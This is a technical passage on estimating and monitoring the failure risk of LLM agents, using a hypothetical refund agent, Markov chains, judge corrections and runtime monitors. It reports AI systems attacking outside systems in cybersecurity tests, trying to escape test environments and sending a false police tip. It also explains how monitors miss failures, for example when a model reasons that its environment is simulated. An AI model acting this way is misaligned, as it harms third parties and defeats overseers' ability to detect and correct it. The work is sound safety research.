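This method misses unannounced changes unless the operator monitors the endpoint separately, which is cheap. The single-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. However, it requires the model's output probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace provided. The monitor by Leshin and colleagues requires only the text of the answers.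 It detected a new model family, version, software stack or numerical precision at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting.

These tests detect that the model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous, and they don't cover the operator's own tools and customers. They are most useful for deciding when to discount old evidence.

Another problem is that frequent releases leave little evidence about each version. If the refund agent handles 1,000 runs a month and its software changes ten times a week, each version completes about 23 runs. An operator who reset the counts after every change would never have a usable record.

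### Why fast forgetting rules out low-rate claims

All four remedies reduce the influence of old evidence, which limits what the operator can say about rare failures. Suppose the operator counts only the latest 1,000 runs and none of them failed. An agent with a true risk of 0.3% would have no failures in 1,000 runs 5% of the time, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.3%. An ageing scheme whose weights add up to 1,000 runs gives the same limit. Even a month without failures would therefore not show that the refund agent's risk had stayed at its original 0.23%.

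The limit is about three divided by the number of runs that count. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, or three months at 1,000 runs a month. A claim of less than 0.01% takes 30,000 runs, or two and a half years, and the agent must have stayed the same throughout. If its endpoint changed at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, the chance of no change in that time would be about 12%, before counting changes to the prompt, tools or customers.

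If the agent really differs between versions, only the current version's runs are evidence about it, and there may be too few of them. A better forgetting rule can't make up for a shortage of runs. The operator can collect more runs per version by testing or by updating less often. Otherwise, it needs a reason to believe that some old evidence still applies.

The operator may have such a reason for part of the model. In the refund example, only the agent's hesitation changed, so the operator could discard the old counts for returns to planning and keep the old record of unauthorised refunds per action. It would then calculate the correct 0.52%, with an interval from 0.14% to 1.15% instead of 0.06% to 1.5%. But the hazard per action takes the longest to check. With two failures in each set of 1,000 actions, the data are consistent with either an unchanged hazard or a doubled one.

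Common transitions help detect a change only if it affects the agent's ordinary behaviour. If a new version starts to treat a customer's insistence as approval, it may plan, act and verify exactly as often as before while issuing twice as many unauthorised refunds. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons. The absence of an alarm is therefore good evidence that the agent's routine is unchanged, but much weaker evidence that its risk is unchanged. An alarm about a harmless change is a less serious error, since it only takes time to investigate.

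### Suspending and revalidating the agent

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that when a provider releases a new version of the underlying model, a financial institution should immediately suspend the agent, discard the record of its normal behaviour and validate the agent again. The institution may not waive this for agents in the upper two of three risk tiers. A changed system prompt also requires validation. For the top tier, the institution must collect at least 500 traces, and people must review at least 10% of them. They tested their framework only in a simulation of 17 agents with artificial data, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works on real agents.

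Testing after each update is sensible because a new version can make new errors even if it is better overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates on six benchmarks and found that average accuracy could rise while the new version failed on tasks the old one had solved. No single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which tasks would be affected.

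Five hundred runs are enough to measure the refund agent's common transitions and would easily reveal its new hesitation, but they are too few to estimate its failure rate precisely. If the operator reinstated the agent only after 500 clean runs, the old version, which fails in 0.23% of runs, would pass just 31% of the time. If the operator allowed up to two failures, the old version would pass 89% of the time, but the riskier new version would also pass 51% of the time.

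The amount of testing and review depends on how often the agent changes. At ten releases a week, the rule would require 5,000 test runs and 500 human reviews every week, for an agent that handles about 230 real requests a week. The operator would have to pin the software version and combine updates, perhaps into one a month. Combining updates delays repairs as well as new faults, and the operator has to switch off automatic updates, which most coding-agent harnesses install by default or prompt users to accept.

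Suspending the agent also costs money, because clerks must do its work. With the earlier figures of $5 for a clerk and $200 for an unauthorised refund, suspension saves money only if the operator expects the new version's risk to exceed 2.5% per run. The hesitant version's risk is 0.52%, well below that. If a failure cost $100,000, the break-even risk would be 0.005%, and suspending the agent after every change would be easy to justify.

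An operator can also restrict the agent instead of stopping it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) suggests separating the writing of a response from the authority to act, so that an assistant may draft the explanation of a refund but not issue the refund without a separate check. After an update, the refund agent could prepare payments for a clerk to approve. The clerk would block unauthorised payments and record each attempt, and the new version would build up its own counts on real requests. Those counts would apply to unsupervised work only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

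## When the model's structure is wrong

A risk model will be wrong if it puts situations with different risks into the same state, even if the agent never changes. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of probabilities would make it reproduce the agent's behaviour. More logs make the probabilities more precise, but they can't separate situations that the model treats as one state.

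### A merged state that hides the risk

Suppose the payment tool sometimes refuses a refund, and the refund agent then goes back to planning and tries again. One attempt in ten follows a refusal. On those attempts the agent looks for a way around the rule, and 2% of them end in an unauthorised refund. On all other attempts the risk is zero.

The five-state chain uses the same "acting" state for every attempt, whether or not it follows a refusal. Of 10,000 attempts, the 1,000 that follow a refusal cause 20 failures and the other 9,000 cause none. The chain therefore gives every attempt a risk of 20/10,000, or 0.2%, the same figure as in the refund agent's original table. Right after a refusal, when a supervisor needs the warning, the risk is actually 2%, ten times as high.

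If a clerk costs $5 per case and an unauthorised refund costs $500, handing a case to the clerk saves money whenever the risk is above 1%. A monitor that uses the merged chain would never hand over a case, and the 20 failures would cost $10,000. A monitor that distinguished the two situations would hand over 1,000 attempts for $5,000 and prevent all 20 failures.

The merged chain still gets the average right. In the formula f = h / (1 − r − 0.05v), h is failures divided by actions. The denominator is the share of actions after which the run ends, or runs divided by actions. With raw frequencies, f is therefore the share of logged runs that failed, regardless of what the agent remembers. The chain can forecast next month's total correctly if nothing changes, but can still be badly wrong about the run in progress.

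The chain also mispredicts the effect of changes. If the tool began to refuse twice as many refunds, an operator might update the probability of returning to planning but keep the old risk of 0.2% per action. The chain would then predict a risk of 0.26% per run, but the true risk would be 0.51% because twice as many attempts would follow a refusal.

Merging can also cause false alarms. If the risk after a refusal were 20% instead of 2%, the merged chain would assign a risk of 2% to every attempt. With a threshold of 1%, the monitor would stop every attempt, including the nine in ten that carry no risk.

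### Why more data does not help

Bayes' rule compares the possible values of a probability by how well they predict the data. In the merged chain, the average log-likelihood per attempt of a failure rate p approaches

0.002 × ln p + 0.998 × ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.2%. A rate of 0.3% scores about 0.00019 lower per attempt. After 10,000 attempts its likelihood is typically about 15% of that of 0.2%, and after 100,000 it is less than a hundred-millionth. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.30% after 10,000 attempts and from 0.19% to 0.21% after a million. It never includes the true risk after a refusal, 2%, or the true risk on other attempts, zero.

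This happens with misspecified models in general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the available model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Here, that model uses the average rate.

Sometimes several wrong models are equally close to the truth. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior can then keep shifting between them forever. Suppose an operator allows only two values for an agent's retry rate, 25% and 75%, and the true rate is 50%. A streak of retries makes the operator nearly certain that the rate is 75%, and a later streak without retries makes the operator nearly certain that it is 25%.

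The steps of an agent's run also depend on one another, which these results don't allow for. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends them to dependent data, under conditions on both the prior and the process that produces the data. Shalizi's example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which ones always come in blocks of even length. An agent would produce such a sequence if it always closed a customer record immediately after opening it and the log marked both steps as "record access". The agent could then do something else only after an even number of accesses in a row.

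A chain that uses only the latest entry converges to a 75% chance that another access follows an access. The true chance is always either 100% or 50%, depending on whether the record is open. Using the last five entries doesn't fully solve this, because after six accesses in a row, those entries don't show whether the agent has just opened a record or closed one. Using more entries brings the model as close to the truth as the operator likes but never makes it exact, and each additional entry doubles the number of probabilities to estimate.

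A credible interval can have the wrong width even as an interval for the average rate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the example of a model that assumes the wrong variance. If the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a 95% interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time. This would happen with a refund agent whose failures came in bursts of four, for instance because one mistaken belief about a customer affected four payments. Because the model treats each payment as separate evidence, it would assume half the real standard deviation for the number of failures.

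### TraceToChain: fitting a chain and testing it

An operator can test whether a chain fits the logs before relying on it. TraceToChain, the program in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fits the chain and tests the fit. It uses Ward's method to form the groups of similar steps described earlier. This method repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least variation within groups.

The chain's states are the groups plus two end states, success and failure. The program estimates the chain's probabilities from the counts, using add-one smoothing. The chain is absorbing, meaning that every run eventually reaches an end state and stays there. The program uses it to calculate the probability of success within any given number of steps.

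The program also calculates credible intervals for these estimates. In traces patterned on ReAct, a common design for agents, the estimated chance of succeeding directly from a retry was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. The program calculates these intervals assuming that the chain's structure is right, so it checks the structure with two tests.

The success-time test compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the one the chain predicts. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) and rejects the chain if a gap that large would be unlikely by chance.

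The order test compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the present state and the one before it. The additional memory can only improve the fit, so the test uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which sets a penalty for every additional parameter. It calculates

−2 × (gain in log-likelihood) + 2 × (number of additional parameters)

and rejects the simpler chain if the result is negative. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

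Le and colleagues tried the tests on artificial traces whose true structure they knew. The tests accepted the fitted chain for all 30 sets of 300 traces generated by an ordinary, first-order Markov chain. Another 15 sets came from a second-order chain, so a first-order model was wrong for every set. The success-time test rejected none of these wrong models, while the order test rejected all of them. A chain can accurately predict how long successful runs take and still be wrong about what the agent does next.

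A further check used 400 generated traces for each of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, a chain was fitted to half the traces and its predictions were compared with the other half. The largest error in the probability of success within a given number of steps was 5.3 percentage points, and the median across frameworks was 4.8 percentage points. The chains passed both tests on all seven frameworks.

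All of these traces were synthetic, generated from Markov chains with some noise added, so the study shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one. Le and colleagues write that it does not prove that real agents' traces are Markov. They left raw runs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, for later because these require stable definitions of each step's features. Even on the synthetic traces, an error of 5.3 points is more than 20 times the refund agent's total risk of 0.23%.

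### Errors that both tests miss

The merged refund chain would pass the order test however much data the operator collected. The agent always plans before it acts, so the state before "acting" is "planning" whether or not the tool has just refused a refund. The refusal happened one step earlier, and a second-order chain uses only the current state and the one before it. The success-time test would probably miss the problem too, because unauthorised refunds are rare and barely affect how long successful runs take.

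An operator who suspects that refusals affect the failure rate can count failures after refusals separately from failures elsewhere. Even two failures are informative, because if refusals made no difference, the chance that both would follow one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But the operator should choose the question before looking at the failures, because testing a hundred such questions would be expected to produce about one result this striking by chance.

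Repeated runs of the same tasks can reveal a different kind of hidden condition. The agent described earlier, which always fails the same fifth of its tasks, succeeds five times in a row on the other 80%. If every run had an independent 20% chance of failure, the agent would succeed five times in a row on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends checking for this gap before treating repeated runs as independent.

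### Adding states, including hidden ones

Once the operator has found the missing distinction, the simplest fix is to add it to the states. The refund chain would need separate planning and acting states for attempts that follow a refusal. Each state would then have less data. In 1,000 attempts, about 100 follow a refusal and about two of those fail. With a weak prior, the 95% interval for the risk after a refusal is roughly 0.4% to 6%, so the operator can't yet tell whether it exceeds the 1% threshold. Splitting the attempts further, by customer or by amount, would leave most states with no failures.

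Sometimes the log doesn't record the condition that matters. For example, an agent may misunderstand the customer early in a conversation and then make errors until the conversation ends. A hidden Markov model represents such a condition as an unobserved state and infers it from the events that the log does record.

Suppose 90% of conversations begin in a good condition, where 1% of tasks fail, and 10% in a bad one, where 20% fail. The risk on the first task is 2.9%. If that task fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the bad condition to

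(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.69

If the condition persists, the risk on the next task is about 14%. A model that treats tasks as independent would still give 2.9%.

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* fits such models to sequences of questions from four benchmark datasets, answered by Anthropic and OpenAI models. It concludes that ignoring dependence between tasks may make reliability estimates overconfident, because clustered failures carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The data come from benchmark questions, so they don't establish how strongly deployed agents' failures cluster.

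The researchers also choose the number of hidden states by comparing how well different numbers predict outcomes that were not used for fitting. More states require more data and computation. The states have no labels, so the operator has to infer what each one means from its failure rates and how long it lasts. The model also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay constant throughout a session, so it is misspecified if they change.

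### Monitors learned as interval hidden Markov models

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) combines hidden states with ranges of probabilities. Its monitors are for systems such as an aircraft that must decide whether to land while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor receives only noisy readings of the vehicles' positions, but during training a simulator provides the true states, so the learning program can count the moves between them.

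The program starts with very wide intervals for all probabilities and narrows them as data arrive. During flight, the monitor calculates the highest risk consistent with the intervals and the readings so far. In a small example, the system moves to a safe state with a probability of 70% to 90% and otherwise to an unsafe one. The sensor gives the same reading in both states, so after that reading the monitor reports a risk of 30%.

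Ordinary sampling would leave the intervals wide in rarely visited states. The program therefore looks for sequences of readings where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart, and simulates more runs near them. On one benchmark with two robots, this reached the same accuracy as ordinary sampling while exploring about two thirds as many states. On an airport benchmark, it made little difference.

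Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with two methods that learn to predict risk directly from readings. One is a regression, and the other is a neural network combined with conformal prediction, which adds error margins. They also calculated how an ideal monitor would perform if given the exact probabilities but the same noisy readings. The table gives error rates averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1 for an airport model with 1,170 states. In the coarse version, they withheld some of the system's variables from the learner.

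| Monitor | Missed violations | False alarms | Missed, coarse version | False alarms, coarse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
| Interval hidden Markov model | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.675 | 0.197 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.754 | 0.172 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.317 | 0.591 |

The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds so lenient that even the ideal monitor rarely raises an alarm. Only the differences between monitors therefore matter. With the full set of states, the interval monitor was close to the ideal one but slightly more cautious. With coarse states, its false alarms rose further above the ideal level. Conformal prediction missed far fewer violations, but only by raising about three times as many false alarms.

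The intervals also protected against having too little data. On a benchmark with two robots, a hidden Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences, while the interval model almost never did. Most of these underestimates were small, but they were large on a benchmark built to include very rarely visited states. The single-probability model had seen too few examples of those states and sometimes assigned a low risk to dangerous situations.

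The interval monitor was less reliable when the model was missing states. In a coarse version of the board game snakes and ladders, it underestimated the risk in some sequences, though in fewer than the ordinary model did. At some thresholds it missed more violations than the ideal monitor, even though its caution should have prevented this. The merged refund chain shows why intervals can't solve this problem. After a million attempts, its interval for the failure rate is 0.19% to 0.21%, so even the upper end is about a tenth of the true risk after a refusal.

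The more cautious interval model also takes more computing time. On a robot benchmark with 2,161 states, learning the interval model took about 110 seconds and calculating each risk took 20 milliseconds, compared with 9 seconds and 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary model. On an airport model with 10,760 states, all the monitors were far from the ideal, and the run on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours.

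None of the benchmarks involved a language model. Training requires a simulator that provides the true states, which are mostly positions for an aircraft and some vehicles. Nobody has a comparable list of true states for a language-model agent.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Skurka and colleagues prove that their intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes that the learned model has the same states as the real system, so it does not apply to the coarse versions.

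ProbGuard's guarantee likewise covers only sampling error within the chosen states. Wang and colleagues call the Markov assumption a primary threat to their results, because coarse states may leave out delayed effects or the influence of earlier events.

Such guarantees still help an operator decide how much data to collect, and they rule out sampling error as the explanation when a well-sampled model makes bad predictions. But an operator who logged a million attempts by the refund agent could report a sampling error of about 0.01 percentage points for the acting state, while the model's error after a refusal would be 1.8 points and more logging would not reduce it. Readers of a "95% confidence" claim should therefore ask which states the model uses and what evidence supports them. Passing the order test is some evidence, but the refund chain shows how limited that evidence can be.

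### Ranking risky moments with a rough model

Defenders of simple models can reply that a monitor doesn't need exact probabilities. If clerks can review only one attempt in ten, the operator mainly needs to know which attempts are riskiest, and a rough model may rank them well even when its probabilities are wrong.

A model with the wrong probabilities can still rank attempts well if it separates the riskier ones from the rest. Suppose a model of the refund agent gives attempts that follow a refusal a risk of 0.5%, and all others 0.1%. Both figures are wrong, but reviewing the highest-ranked tenth of attempts would still catch every unauthorised refund. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks attempts, is about 0.95, the same as with the correct figures. The merged chain, which treats both kinds of attempt alike, has exactly the right average risk, but it gives every attempt the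 same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

There is some evidence that simple models of real agents can rank runs. Cho and colleagues' state-machine monitor ranked coding runs before they ended, though it used some information that a Markov chain leaves out.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) groups steps by how well they help predict failure, so two calls to different tools can belong to the same group. For each unfinished run, it estimates the probability of failure within a chosen number of further steps and warns when the estimate first reaches a threshold. For the refund agent, a method like this could learn to separate attempts that follow a refusal, if the log records refusals and there are enough labelled failures.

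To test whether a rough model ranks moments usefully, an operator should freeze it and score every attempt in later runs that were not used to build it. The operator should compare attempts at the same stage of the same kind of task, since a model could otherwise do well just by giving high scores to risky tasks or long runs. The operator should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as sending every retry to a clerk. The model is worth using if it catches more failures than that rule with the same number of reviews, and early enough for the clerk to act.

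Even if the model ranked risks well, that would not justify using its figures to set a threshold based on costs or to claim a failure rate. The operator would first have to check the figures against observed frequencies, separately for each situation that might matter. For example, if the true risk is 2%, 300 attempts after refusals would produce about six failures, but the merged chain predicts 0.6.

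## When failures are miscounted

Comparing a risk model's probabilities with observed frequencies works only if someone has counted the failures correctly. The count comes from the judge, the person or program that labels the runs. When failures are rare, even a very good judge's labels can give a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of ten, and the risk model learns that rate.

### How false alarms swamp a rare rate

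Suppose an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The judge catches 90% of the failures, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99.9% of the good runs, which is its specificity. It therefore flags 0.1% of good runs by mistake. In a million runs, the labels would come out roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
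| All runs | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 0.11% of runs, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%, and 92% of its flags are false. An operator who used these labels in a Bayesian update would get a 95% credible interval of about 0.103% to 0.116%, far above the true rate.

These labels also make changes in the agent hard to detect. If the agent began to fail twice as often, the flagged rate would rise only from 0.109% to 0.118%. If the judge's false alarms doubled instead, the flagged rate would nearly double even though the agent had not changed. The judge's errors matter little when failures are common. With a true failure rate of 20%, the same judge would flag 18.1% of runs.

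Even with an average sensitivity of 90%, the judge may miss the most serious failures. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In the incident it found most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation.

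### Correcting for the judge's errors

If p is the true failure rate, the flagged rate q is made up of caught failures and false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from runs that people have also labelled. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, or 0.01%, the true rate.

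A small error in the measured false-alarm rate can change the corrected failure rate a lot, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. The judge flags 0.109% of all runs and 0.1% of good ones, a difference of only 0.009 percentage points. If the operator had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.09%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.021%, about twice the true rate. If the operator had measured it as 0.11%, the corrected rate would be negative.

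Such errors are hard to avoid. If people check 10,000 good runs, they should expect ten false alarms. Any count above ten makes the corrected rate negative, and this happens by chance about 42% of the time. Rounding a negative rate up to zero would only hide the problem. To reduce the standard error of the false-alarm rate to a third of those 0.009 points, people would have to check more than a million good runs, and with that much checking they could count the failures directly.

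The corrected rate is less certain when the judge is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance grows with 1/J², where J is the denominator of the formula. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, J is 0.2, so an error in the flagged rate becomes five times as large in the corrected rate. The paper also warns against using one set of judge error rates to compare different models. The same applies to new versions of an agent. If a new version's wording raised the judge's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.12% and the operator kept the old correction, the agent would appear to fail three times as often.

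The operator can more cheaply have people check every flagged run. For a million runs, that means 1,090 reviews, which would confirm 90 failures. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 failures. False alarms no longer distort the estimate, and an error in the sensitivity has a limited effect. If the judge caught only 60% of failures, the true number would be 150.

Measuring the sensitivity still requires known failures, and 10,000 runs picked at random contain only about one. The operator can plant failures in the logs, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

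### Combining human labels with a judge's

Other methods combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set from the judge. Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate that people found and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-labelled set)

Suppose people find 8 failures in 100 runs. The judge flags 9 of the same runs, including 7 of the failures, but it flags 12% of another 10,000 runs. The human sample therefore probably contained fewer failures than usual. PPI++, a common version of the method, corrects for this by multiplying the 3-point difference between the judge's two rates by a weight λ and adding the result to the human estimate of 8%. It chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the final estimate. Here λ is about 0.76, which gives an estimated failure rate of 10.3%.

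With enough human labels, this estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. But if people label 1,000 runs and find no failures, PPI++ sets λ, the weight given to the judge's labels, to zero. The estimated failure rate is then zero, however many runs the judge has flagged.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood instead. The method finds the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make all the labels most probable. It restricts the judge's two rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. For example, if people found ten failures and the judge had flagged nine of them, the sensitivity would have to lie between about 71% and 94%. These limits prevent implausible estimates when human labels are scarce.

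In tests on a small model's classifications of toxic comments and another model's unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version that made separate estimates for three levels of judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the answers. These gains are modest, since a 30% lower squared error means that the typical error is about 16% smaller. The method's restrictions can also introduce a bias that more data will not remove, so an unrestricted fit does better with enough data.

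The method did poorly on rare failures. The lowest true failure rate that Shen and colleagues tried was 1%, in a simulation with 10,000 judge labels. Even with 100 human labels and a judge that caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged only 1% of good runs, the estimates averaged 1.8%. Simply counting the judge's flags would have given 2.0%. The root-mean-square error was 7.7 percentage points, so some estimates were far too high.

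They also prove that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate matters much more than an equal error in the sensitivity. At 1 failure in 10,000 runs, it matters about 10,000 times as much. For failures this rare, checking the flags by hand is still the better choice.

### Correct outcomes reached by luck

A judge that looks only at the outcome will pass an agent that broke the rules but still produced the right result. For example, suppose an airline allows refunds within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks its agent to cancel a booking they say they made this morning. If the agent cancels without looking up the booking date and the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct.

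*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a latent failure and measures how often it happens. The study ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks from τ²-verified, a corrected version of τ²-bench. A tool called ToolGuard turned the airline's written policy into code that checks each state-changing action. For every such action, the study's program replayed the check, noted the information the check needed, and searched the trace for an earlier step where the agent had obtained it. If there was no such step and the final state was correct, the run counted as a latent failure.

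Latent failures occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs with state-changing tool calls. GPT-5-chat had the highest share, with 17 in 98 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 14 in 116. In the most common latent failure, the agent changed a customer's flight without checking that the new flight was available. Models that broke the policy more often did not clearly have more latent failures, so the number of visible violations is a poor guide to the number of hidden ones.

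The study also shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the code used to detect failures. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found latent failures in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every latent failure, but it often overlooked checks that the agents had made, so it put the rate at 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. Rabinovich and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's code for their results, though they had compared it with human labels for only these two of the six agents.

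A risk model should treat a skipped check as a separate state, because the resulting risk depends on how many customers make false claims. If the refund agent skips the check in 12% of refunds and 1% of customers make false claims, about 0.12% of refunds are unauthorised. If 10% of customers make false claims, the figure rises to about 1.2% with the same agent. If all customers were honest, the record would contain no unauthorised refunds, even though the agent still skipped checks.

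### Failures discovered late

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test in which it made up and carried out tasks on random web pages. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logins and purchases but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". During those months, a failure rate calculated from the test logs would have counted this run as safe.

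Careful searches can miss failures too. Anthropic reported three cybersecurity incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had overlooked. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, but 7 in 481 million would be a misleading failure rate because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and this kind of failure could hardly occur without it.

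Delays in discovering failures make recent runs look safer than older ones. If the refund agent handles 10,000 runs a month, it issues about 23 unauthorised refunds. Suppose the operator discovers half of them by the end of the same month, 80% by the end of the next, and the rest a month later. At the end of the third month, the records contain 23 failures from the first month, 18 from the second and 12 from the third, which looks like improvement. A sliding window that covers only the latest month would give an estimate of about half the true risk, and an update released that month would appear to have made the agent safer.

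The operator can divide each month's count by the share of failures it expects to have discovered so far, which gives about 23 for every month. This requires a record of when each failure happened and when somebody noticed it. The correction doesn't account for failures that nobody ever notices.

### Runs cut short and failures prevented

Interrupted runs bias the estimate if they tend to be riskier than the others, like the crashes described earlier. If 2 of 1,000 runs fail and 100 time out, counting the timeouts as safe gives a failure rate of 0.2%, and leaving them out gives 0.22%. If all 100 timed-out runs would have failed, the rate would be 10.2%.

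Interventions cause the same problem systematically, because they stop the riskiest runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so nobody observes what the model would have done next.

If a risk model counts such runs as safe, the monitor will eventually stop handing over cases that are still risky. In the earlier example, 2% of the refund agent's attempts after a refusal end in an unauthorised refund, and the monitor hands a case to a clerk when the estimated risk is above 1%. The model starts with 20 failures in 1,000 such attempts. The monitor hands over the next 1,000, and the operator's program records them all as safe. The estimate falls to 20 in 2,000, or 1%, so the monitor stops handing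 cases over. About 20 of the next 1,000 attempts then end in an unauthorised refund.

To prevent this, the operator should record how each run ended and keep unknown outcomes apart from safe ones.

| What happened | How to count it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised refund went through | Failure | Dates of the refund and of its discovery |
| A guard blocked an unauthorised refund | Prevented failure | The proposed payment and the rule it broke |
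| The monitor stopped the run earlier | Unknown outcome | The state, the calculated risk and the agent's planned action |
| The run crashed or timed out | Unknown outcome | The last state and the cause |
| The run finished normally | Safe for now | Who or what judged it, and when |

Prevented failures should count towards the estimate of how often the agent would fail unsupervised, but not towards the failure rate of the agent and guard together. The operator needs the unsupervised estimate to decide whether it can remove the guard. ToolGuard, for instance, can block an action and prompt the agent to revise its plan. The run may then finish correctly, but the record should still include the blocked attempt. When the monitor hands a case to a clerk, the clerk can note whether the refund the agent was about to make was authorised. If the clerk finds that 20 in 1,000 were unauthorised, the unsupervised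 estimate stays at 2%.

Better counting can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) estimates a safeguard's effect by comparing the number of incidents before and after it is introduced. If recorded unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20 after human approval is introduced, the estimated effectiveness is 80%. But if staff noticed only half of the unauthorised actions before they began reviewing every action, the original number was 200 and the effectiveness is 90%.

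### A language model's assessment as evidence

A language model can give a probability that something is wrong instead of a yes-or-no label. Dixon proposes feeding these probabilities into a Bayesian filter, which tracks a hidden condition as evidence arrives. A Markov chain first predicts the probability of each condition from the previous step. The filter then multiplies each prediction by the language model's probability raised to a power η between 0 and 1, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The language model's answer has no effect when η is 0 and its full effect when η is 1. Values in between reduce its effect, which guards against overconfidence.

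Suppose the chain predicts a 10% chance that the refund agent has misunderstood the customer, and a language model that reads the conversation estimates it at 80%. The result is 31% with η = 1 and 18% with η = 0.5.

The formula treats the language model's answer as new evidence, but that answer may already account for how common misunderstandings are. If the model finds nothing unusual and therefore answers 10%, the filter with η = 1 lowers the probability from 10% to 1.2%. Repeated readings cause another error because the filter counts the same evidence each time. If the model answers 80% three times because of the same sentence, and the condition persists, the filter raises the probability from 10% to 88%. Tempering reduces both errors but does not remove them.

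Dixon tested the filter on stock-market data from 2021 to 2025, not on agents' logs. A language model assigned probabilities to four market conditions, ranging from "confident" to "crisis". After filtering, "neutral" was the most likely condition on 84% of days, and the probabilities of the two worst conditions rose during the tariff turmoil of March and April 2025. These results are plausible, but the language model's training data may have covered some of these events.

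The experiment does not show that the probabilities are calibrated, i.e. that conditions rated at 80% occur about 80% of the time. Dixon defines a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, but does not report its value. The labels for what happened come from rules of thumb about market movements, which Dixon does not treat as the truth. The paper's table of parameters also omits η.

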